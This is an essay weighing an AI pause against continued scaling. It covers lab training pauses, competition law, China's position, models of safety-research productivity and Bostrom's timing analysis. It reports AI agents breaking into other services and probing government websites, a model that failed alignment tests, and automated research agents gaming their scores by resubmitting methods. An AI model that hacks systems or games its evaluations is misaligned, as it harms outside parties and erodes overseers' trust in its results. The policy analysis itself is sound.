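After its agents attacked Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and several other services in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a further reason, which was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 18 August, the largest planned run and much other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI had also extended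 its monitoring to all training in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring used compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitored.

OpenAI paused training again in September after agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Of these stops, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model was the longest with a stated length.

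So companies will sometimes stop while their rivals carry on, at least for a few weeks. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, because its models were breaking into other people's computers and it could expect lawsuits and new regulations if they did it again. A company may be less willing to stop when the danger is mostly to other people, or when no incident has yet made it obvious.

Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company has paused training. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business press about OpenAI "slamming on the brakes", reported some readers' suspicions that the August pause was marketing, or that labs would learn to blame safety when a training run went badly. Liu noted that investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth and wondered whether any lab would delay while its competitors sped up. OpenAI was also short of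 compute. By September it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, according to Siddiqui.

Someone who cites these stops as proof that companies scale carefully can't consistently say that no company would ever pause. Two weeks of restraint after an embarrassing accident are also not evidence that companies would keep a ten-year agreement.

### What stood in the way

Competition law makes it harder for companies to slow down together. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, but Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. Gan notes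 that American guidance allows competitors to develop some kinds of shared standards, and that an agreement on the pace of research differs from one on prices.

This obstacle affects voluntary pacing more than a pause imposed by law, because companies that obey a law have not made a deal with each other. Campaigners for a legal pause can fairly point this out, as long as they also acknowledge how hard the law would be to pass.

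Companies have also spent heavily on the assumption that AI will keep advancing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors would lose a lot of money in a long halt, so even a company that intends to slow down is a less reliable partner in a pause.

The US government could have made a slowdown binding, but Trump rejected the idea because he thought it would help China. The White House accord that followed contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race. It could still lower the danger if it led companies to do more safety work.

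### What China wants, and how far behind it is

Estimates of how far China trails the United States vary. The 2023 debaters often assumed a two-year gap, and Gan's earlier model of two countries assumed six months. Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark scores put the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. These figures cover only announced AI models, so an unreleased American model would make the true gap longer and a secret Chinese one would make it shorter.

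Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by evading export controls and by using "distillation attacks", or training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. It thinks stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with these developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends, so its account needs checking against other evidence. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates support the part about chips.

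If Anthropic is right about copying, an American pause would slow China too. This happens in Gan's two-country model, where the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. People who say that China depends on American models should therefore worry less that it would overtake the US during a short pause. Blocking the copying might widen the gap, but any progress China then made would not depend on American models, so an American pause would do less to slow it.

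It is harder to tell what the Chinese government wants. In its 2017 AI plan, it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* says that Beijing sees AI as a crucial source of national power but prioritizes applying it in areas such as surveillance, manufacturing and the armed forces. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal.

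Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a race. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society disputes that it does in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* accepts that there is a contest, but stresses America's efforts to slow Chinese companies and argues that the rivalry has held back an international safety framework. American officials and AI companies, by contrast, often treat it as obvious that China is pushing for dominance.

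Some people in China are interested in limiting AI. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, joined Western colleagues in proposing that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation in 2025, though he emphasized sharing the technology as much as restraining it. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping, and describes a joint slowdown as unlikely but possible.

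Most of this evidence fits several interpretations. China would still want smuggled chips if it wanted AI mainly for its factories, and it would still send its scientists to safety conferences if it were planning a secret project. It seems safest to give some weight to several views of China and work out what each implies for pausing and for continuing to scale.

### The same rival in both options

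| View of the rival | What happens if the leader pauses | What happens if the leader keeps scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Races regardless, mostly on its own research | Overtakes if the pause outlasts the lead | Overtakes if careful testing uses up the lead |
| Races regardless, mostly by copying | Slows too, but eventually catches up | Stays close behind unless the leader stops the copying |
| Slows if it can see others slow | Keeps an agreement that it can check | Would also keep shared safety standards that it can check |
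| Wants useful products, not superintelligence | Is unlikely to use the pause to seize a decisive lead | Gives the leader little reason to hurry |

Scaling advocates often assume a fast rival when they discuss a pause and a much slower one when they discuss scaling. They warn that China would use any American halt to get ahead, yet they assume that American companies that keep scaling will have time to test each model, fix its faults and hold back the dangerous ones. A seven-month lead allows only about seven months of delay, whether the leader takes them as one pause or spreads them over several models. If Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days delayed each new model by the full 90 days, it would use up that lead by the third model.

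A consistent advocate of scaling could say that careful testing takes far less time than a useful pause, but should then estimate both times. Extending America's lead now and using it for safety later only postpones the slowdown.

Pause advocates often make the opposite switch. They describe executives who gamble with everyone's lives and governments that care only about winning, then expect the same people to keep a treaty. This is consistent if they think the rivals are in a coordination game, where each races because the others do and could slow down once it saw them stop. But then the rivals are not especially reckless, and they might also keep less drastic agreements, such as common safety standards or a limit on how fast they scale. If the rivals don't believe in the danger, a treaty needs penalties large enough to make racing unprofitable.

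AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors into each country's labs to watch the research, so that a slowdown wouldn't depend on good character. It argues that America and China may at some point both have reasons to accept this. It still has to explain why a government that doubted the danger would let the auditors in.

The terms of an agreement can matter a great deal. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it let American inspectors onto its missile sites under a 1987 agreement. It would have been wrong to forecast either that the Soviets would always cheat or that they would always keep the agreements they signed.

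## Whether extra time would be turned into safety

If every rival did slow down, the extra time would make AI safer mainly through what people learned in it. Continued scaling relies on learning too, because developers have to find out how to control each stronger model before it does serious harm. So both options depend on how much safety a month of research produces and whether researchers need stronger models to produce it, and nobody has measured either.

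### Alignment research before capable models

Belrose argued in 2023 that safety research had already been tried without capable models, with little success. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, people worried about AI had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments. MIRI, then at the forefront, has since admitted that its efforts failed, and Belrose thought Stuart Russell's "assistance game" research, begun in 2016, had turned out mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Progress came once researchers had language models to work on. Belrose expected a pause to bring the old conditions back, with plausible speculation becoming orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it.

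The years before 2020 were not much like a pause, though. The field was tiny, so a lack of people and money may explain some of its slow progress. A pause now would also leave researchers with much stronger models than GPT-4, which Belrose imagined them being stuck with. Amodei expects research on current models to achieve much more than research would have in 2023.

It is unclear how well lessons from today's models would apply to later ones. In an online discussion, one critic of a pause compared the problem to making a modern jet engine more reliable with only propeller planes from the Second World War to work on. If safety methods have a 25% chance of failing at each new generation, as the critic suggested, a method developed during a pause would have about a 32% chance of still working four generations later, unless researchers kept testing and repairing it.

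That is a good reason to keep studying new models as they appear. But if scaling continues, each new model has the same 25% chance of arriving with safeguards that don't work, and developers would have to notice before the model did much damage. A supporter of pausing replied that repeated testing is good enough only if the chance of failure shrinks towards zero, and wanted the pause to find out how to achieve that.

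### What companies give to safety now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It added that this share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, but it did not commit to a larger share for safety.

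*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions two much higher targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The White House accord sets no figure.

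Publications are another rough guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an essay from January 2026, counted the companies' publications and found that the share devoted to safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic. The essay acknowledged that safety research might have held steady while the rest of the company published more.

### What AI agents can do for alignment research

AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves, which would change how much of it can be done in a month. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested such automated research on ten known faults, including flattering users, lying under pressure and inventing facts.

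For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared their results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five public tests, but the researchers hid a further test from them. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

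The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

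In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on that data scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This gives some support to Belrose's hope that each generation can help align the next. It also suggests that a pause could be productive, since the chips it freed could run a great many of these agents.

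Both inferences apply only to faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and that new or rare faults have no tests for agents to improve on. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

When there is no test, somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI models seem much weaker at that. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested their judgment in AI research generally, not in safety research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and experts compared some of them with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind on likelihood of success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst.

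The extra months from a pause might produce a lot of progress on known faults but much less on the problems that worry campaigners most, such as a model that hides its intentions. The same goes for extra months of scaling. Someone who expects AI agents to solve alignment while companies keep building should also expect them to be useful during a pause, though a pause would delay better ones.

### How the best policy depends on productivity

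Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In the model, a lab normally spends 50% of its compute on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies every later danger by e^(−S). Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share s, so the speed of learning compared with normal is

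y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%).

If a pause moved all capability compute to safety, the safety share would rise to 55% and learning would be 2.16 times as fast. If all compute went to customers instead, learning would fall to half its normal speed.

To estimate productivity, Gan starts with the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict system of outside risk assessment could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause with the usual safety share would have the same effect, which implies that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. This figure rests on one judgment and one assumption, so the most useful results show what happens if it is wrong.

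The table gives the chance of catastrophe under different rules. Gan adjusts each rule to delay AI by at most 12 months, except for the safety minimum, which causes no delay. Gan also sets the underlying danger so that full speed always carries a 75% risk.

| Rule | A quarter as productive | Half as productive | As assumed | 1.5 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
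| Pause, all compute to customers | 69% | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 54% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 60% | 40% | 16% | 7% |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | 68% | 60% | 46% | 34% |
| Cap on danger per month | over 99% | 96% | 65% | 15% |

If safety research is weak, the best of these rules is a pause that moves compute to safety. If it is strong, minimum shares for customers and safety do slightly better, because they slow capability research while safety research continues throughout. The monthly cap ranges from disastrous when safety research is weak to quite good when it is strong. It slows labs late, when their models are already dangerous to keep running, so it does harm unless research during the delay is very productive. Minimum shares would also raise the risk, by 5.4 percentage points, if safety research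 achieved nothing, because labs would spend longer at each dangerous level.

Gan also tests Belrose's point that stronger models make safety research more productive. Suppose a lab can pause once for 12 months, use the freed compute for safety, and then resume its usual schedule a year late.

- If productivity stays constant and all knowledge remains useful, the best time to pause is immediately, which cuts the risk to 15%.
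- If productivity triples as models improve, pausing immediately is still best, because early knowledge protects everything that comes later.
- If half the knowledge goes out of date but productivity stays constant, waiting about two months gains almost nothing.
- If productivity triples and half the knowledge goes out of date, it is best to wait about nine months, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

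In this model, waiting is worthwhile only if both of Belrose's worries apply, and even then it gains only about 3 points. But the model starts with AI that can already automate software engineering, so it cannot show whether 2023 was too early. A threefold rise is also small compared with the change Belrose describes, in which research went from achieving almost nothing to making real progress.

### Promising safety and speed together

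A government might want to promise that monthly danger will stay below a cap and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in Gan's scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months. A one-year delay would allow 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in Gan's scenario, no government could keep both promises.

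Gan finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of that figure. The lab uses all its compute for safety for a year, then follows its normal development schedule. Because compute has quadrupled by then, the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research and can keep the rest on safety. The growing stock of chips, which critics of a pause consider a dangerous overhang, supplies the compute for the safety work. At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a company or government accepting that.

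### Funding safety without slowing down

In the allocation paper, Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking compute from customers to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8% would cut the risk from 75% to 58% without delaying any advance. Giving safety its largest share at the start would cut the risk to 51%. That share would be more than a third of the lab's compute and would fall to 5% by the time capability was halfway to its final level, around month 15 of 18. Over the 18 months, customers would lose the equivalent of 2.1 months of service.

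At that level of sacrifice, letting the lab slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than 1 percentage point. Slowing down helps more if society will accept a larger sacrifice. If customers give up six times as much, the best plan without a slowdown leaves a 30% risk, and the best plan with one leaves 14.5% to 21%, depending on how much compute customers can use once development is finished. Less productive safety research favours taking compute from customers over slowing down. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research at a constant rate would not be worthwhile at the smaller sacrifice.

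Supporters of scaling could fairly use these results to argue that safety funding can achieve much of what a pause would. Anthropic's accounts complicate that argument, because at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, mostly research, internal use and free users. With so much compute in research, each percentage point moved to safety causes less delay, and Gan concludes that the extra compute for safety should come from slowing capability work.

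Either kind of funding is also hard to check. Anthropic's 6% relies on best-effort labels, and the company manages its compute as a single pool. A lab could meet a minimum by calling capability research safety research, and some work is both. Belrose thought safety and capability research were almost inseparable. If so, a pause that moves compute to safety would not stop progress in capabilities, and a government that banned everything useful for capabilities would also ban much safety research.

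### Who would pay for the safety work

Campaigners for a pause can compare a pause that moves compute to safety (20%) with scaling at full speed (75%). Their opponents can compare scaling with a safety minimum (46%) with a pause that gives all the compute to customers (63%). If both options fund safety, the figure is 20% for the pause and 46% for scaling. If neither does, it is 63% for the pause and 75% for scaling. The pause does better in both cases, but Gan assumes that labs obey the rules and leaves out what rivals would do, which favours the pause.

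A pause would not automatically free anyone for safety work. Companies would still have customers to serve and investors to satisfy, so they might use their spare chips to sell more of their existing products, and they might lay off researchers who could no longer work on new models. One participant in the online discussion thought a company might have to fire three-quarters of its staff to survive a pause of several years. The most encouraging evidence is that Anthropic moved staff to safety work when it delayed its next model, but Anthropic had chosen that delay.

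Supporters of scaling cannot assume that safety research will get the money either. Companies have known for years that it is short of resources, and competition gives each of them a reason to use additional chips for capabilities instead. The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to devote at least 25% of their compute to published safety research. A government could attach that condition to a pause or to continued scaling. Without it, a forecast for either option should assume that safety research gets roughly the resources it gets now.

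## A comparison on equal terms, worked through with numbers

Forecasters should treat many assumptions, including safety funding, the same way for both options. One way is to fill in the same form for each option before estimating any risks. The entries below describe an invented example.

| | Continuing | Seeking a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every frontier developer, American, Chinese or other | The US, China and the countries that host most AI chips, if they agree |
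| What is limited | Nothing by law; companies decide which models to hold back | Training above a compute threshold; existing models stay in use |
| Trigger | None; restraint would probably follow an incident | A signed treaty |
| Duration | Open-ended | Five years |
| Exit | A new law, or a shock that changes governments' minds | The threshold rises in steps as models pass agreed tests |
| Enforcement | Company policies, outside evaluators, lawsuits | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions |
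| Likely failures | A close race, hurried testing, stolen models | No agreement, cheating, collapse, wasted time |
| Political will required | Enough to hold back a profitable model | Enough to sign a treaty and keep it through several elections |

The form compares attempts because nobody can guarantee the outcomes. A government or campaigner may try for a lasting pause and fail, and an attempt to keep a careful company in the lead may fail too.

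Evidence for one row may have little bearing on the others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is an encouraging sign of the political will a pause needs, but it does not show that the Senate would ratify a treaty or that China would sign one. The paper also warns that a lack of verification methods could make a joint moratorium less feasible, which is a problem for the enforcement row even if the policy is popular.

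### The calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method and are not forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI kills nearly everyone by 2060. Both options need the same end date, and it must fall after the pause ends. Otherwise the pause would look safer just because it delayed the danger past that date.

| What happens | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Chance × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
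| **Continuing** | | | |
| A careful leader keeps a comfortable lead | 0.20 | 12% | 2.4% |
| Close race | 0.65 | 35% | 22.8% |
| Late restraint after an incident | 0.15 | 25% | 3.8% |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **28.9%** |
| **Seeking a pause** | | | |
| Governments never agree | 0.60 | 28.9% | 17.3% |
| They agree, but the pause collapses | 0.20 | 35% | 7.0% |
| The pause holds and people use it well | 0.15 | 10% | 1.5% |
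| The pause holds but people waste it | 0.05 | 28% | 1.4% |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **27.2%** |

If governments never agree, development continues as it would have anyway, so the risk is the 28.9% from the top half of the table. A collapse leads to a close race. A wasted pause barely lowers the risk, because it postpones the danger without leaving anyone better prepared.

The same table supports three very different claims.

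| Comparison | Pause | Scaling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal pause, realistic scaling | 10% | 28.9% | Favours the pause by 18.9 points |
| Realistic pause, ideal scaling | 27.2% | 12% | Favours scaling by 15.2 points |
| Both realistic | 27.2% | 28.9% | Favours the pause by 1.7 points |

The first two are the diagonal comparisons that advocates tend to make, and each gives its side a big advantage. The options are close when they are compared on equal terms.

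### What would change the answer

The difference in risk between the options is the chance of an agreement multiplied by how much an agreement would lower the risk. In the example, the average risk once governments have agreed is about 24.8%, so the difference is 0.40 × (28.9% − 24.8%), or about 1.7 points.

The chance of agreement therefore affects the size of the difference but not which option is better. Halving that chance would halve the pause's advantage. The claim that China will never sign is a good reason to expect little from a campaign, but it doesn't show that the campaign would do harm unless failed campaigns make things worse. Continuing would be better if a failed attempt raised the risk by more than about 2.8 points. A failed attempt might also lower the risk, for example if companies spent more on safety to prevent a ban.

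A president with a treaty ready to sign faces a different choice from a campaigner. The president compares 24.8% with 28.9%, so the pause is ahead by about 4 points instead of 1.7.

| Change to the example | Continuing | Seeking a pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 27.2% | Favours the pause by 1.7 points |
| A collapse carries a 45% risk instead of 35% | 28.9% | 29.2% | Favours scaling by 0.3 |
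| A careful leader is twice as likely, and a close race less likely | 24.3% | 24.5% | Favours scaling by 0.2 |
| Half the collapses become pauses that hold and that people use well | 28.9% | 24.7% | Favours the pause by 4.2 |

The result changes sign when the risk after a collapse passes about 43%, which is 8 points above the risk in an ordinary close race. The risk could be that high if the agreement broke down after years of chip-building. That seems less likely if it broke down within months, or if governments had capped chip production.

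### What the risk of catastrophe leaves out

The calculation leaves out the benefits that a pause would delay. Suppose a pause delays AI by one year if it collapses and by five if it holds. Counting the 60% chance of no agreement, the average delay is 1.2 years. About 62 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to at most about 74 million deaths, even if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1.7 percentage points would save, on average, nearly 140 million of the little over 8 billion people alive. The pause would still save more lives than the delay loses, but the two figures would be about equal if a successful pause lasted ten years instead of five and lowered the risk no further. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the pause, while counting the illness and poverty that AI could relieve would weaken it.

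The calculation above also leaves out the risk of concentrated power. Continuing is least likely to end in catastrophe when one careful company is far ahead, but that company, or the government that controls it, might then be able to dominate everyone else. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by Nick Bostrom, one reader worried about AI that works perfectly for a few powerful people and lets them rule the rest forever. The calculation would count that as a success. A pause could also give too much power to the people enforcing it. A fuller table would estimate the chance of lasting tyranny for every outcome of both options.

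Finally, the calculation assumes governments can make the decision only once. Continuing now might make it impossible to stop later, because chips spread and people copy models. If late restraint became impossible and its 15% probability were reassigned to a close race, the risk from continuing would rise to 30.4%, and the pause's advantage would grow from 1.7 to 2.3 points. But if governments pause too early and the pause doesn't seem to have prevented anything bad, voters may refuse to support another one when it matters.

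### Bostrom's case for speed

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to weigh the benefits of speed against the risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He adopts a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people alive today.

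His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI permanently lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

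The next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Before a launch, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful one, the rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk from launching falls by a fixed fraction g each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more expected life than the deaths during the wait cost. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

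p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Best delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right entry, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that the formula gives 31.4.)

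Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also calls for only a short wait because the work is soon done. The 28.9% from the invented example would justify a delay of about four years if the risk fell by 10% a year, and no delay if it fell by 1% a year.

Bostrom then adds refinements, some of which change the answer a lot. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. If people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives, the best choice is to wait 4.4 years.

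In the later models, safety research speeds up once researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. Bostrom assumes they could then cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. People can then launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

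### How far the results can be trusted

The recommended pauses partly reflect the schedule Bostrom assumed. The most common lengths in his tables, 3.6 months and 1.3 years, match the times at which the two fast stages of research end. If the fast progress lasted three years, the best pause would often be longer. His preference for a late pause also depends on this burst of progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, postponing a pause makes it more valuable only under certain conditions, and if the pause moves compute to safety, postponing it also delays the extra safety research.

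The death rate matters even more. A constant rate of one person in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number Bostrom cites. That rate gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths over the next few years, because most people alive today are not close to death. With the actual death rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. Accounting for the aging of today's population would shorten that somewhat.

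The best delay also depends on moral assumptions. Another reader asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same case, the best delay would rise from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Older work that counts future generations tends to accept much longer delays. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recalls that Bostrom once concluded that a delay of over 10 million years could be worth a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, though that is still far below the 19% and 69% in Bostrom's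 basic model. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concluded that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats, such as engineered diseases, and to increase it if those threats are greater.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people would never accept a large chance of extinction in return for a very long life. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and is appalled that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He also complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusions by saying they follow only from the person-affecting view.

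Bostrom replied to similar criticisms in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it is worth working out because it may be part of a better view. He also said that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. Both replies are reasonable, but they limit what the paper can show. Unlike a patient who has risky surgery, whoever launches superintelligence would be gambling with everyone's life, not just their own.

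### A list of failures for one side only

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Besides loopholes, overhang and permanent bans, he worries that a national-security exemption could push AI work into the military, that warnings that come to nothing could discredit the people who gave them, and that a recession could make people more hostile to one another. He does not give a matching list for continuing to scale AI. Such a list might include the following.

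- The leading company skips the final pause because a rival is close behind.
- A model fails its safety tests and executives release it anyway.
- Governments put the leading labs under military control to win the race.
- A serious accident leads to a hurried and badly designed ban.
- AI helps somebody make a biological weapon before anyone has a defence.

Bostrom could reply that his models already count the worst way continuing could fail, because in them every launch carries a chance of killing everyone. He also says that the paper does not support any particular policy on its own, and that even a failed campaign might bring in more money for safety.

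The first reply has some force, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" also works only if somebody can pause at the last moment. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead in AI and that any lead is a few months, yet the best final pause in his tables is often more than a year. He suggests that America and China could both suspend large training runs for a while, with inspectors checking that they do. That might work, but it has many of the problems he lists for other pauses.

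He also says that nearly superintelligent AI could spread weapons or start a war, and gives this as a reason to keep the final pause short. But hurrying to build such AI would bring the same dangers sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

In the worked example, an attempt at a pause fails or is wasted 85% of the time, so the failures Bostrom lists matter a great deal. But the possible failures of continuing to scale AI need the same attention.

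### Mistakes this kind of calculation invites

The most obvious problem is false precision. Nobody can tell a 35% risk from a 40% one, yet the example gives a difference of 1.7 points. If the risk after a collapse could be anywhere from 25% to 45%, the result ranges from 3.7 points in favour of the pause to 0.3 points in favour of scaling. It would be more honest to say the options came out about even. Forecasters can also rerun the calculation with different assumptions, as Gan does by refitting a model for a full-speed takeoff of 36 months as well as 18.

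A forecaster can also get almost any answer by choosing which outcomes to include. They might list a world dictatorship as a possible result of a pause but leave out a company or president using AI to seize power if scaling continues. People tend to think an outcome is more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen, so a longer list of failures can by itself raise the estimated risk. It helps to ask an opponent to write the list for the option you prefer.

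The hardest mistake to notice is treating related probabilities as independent. The example assumes that the chance of an agreement is unrelated to how dangerous AI would be without one, but the same conditions affect both.

Suppose governments would agree to a pause only if they already cooperated well, and that continuing would carry a 20% risk if they did and about a 35% risk if they did not. The overall risk from continuing could still be 28.9%. But agreeing to a pause would then raise the risk from 20% to 24.8%, and seeking one would carry 1.9 percentage points more risk overall than continuing.

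Now suppose governments would agree only after something had frightened them, when continuing would carry a 40% risk. With the same 28.9% overall, seeking a pause would be 6.1 points better. The chances of agreement, collapse and success are the same in both cases. In practice they would differ, because governments that cooperate well are less likely to let an agreement collapse. A forecaster should therefore estimate them separately for each case.
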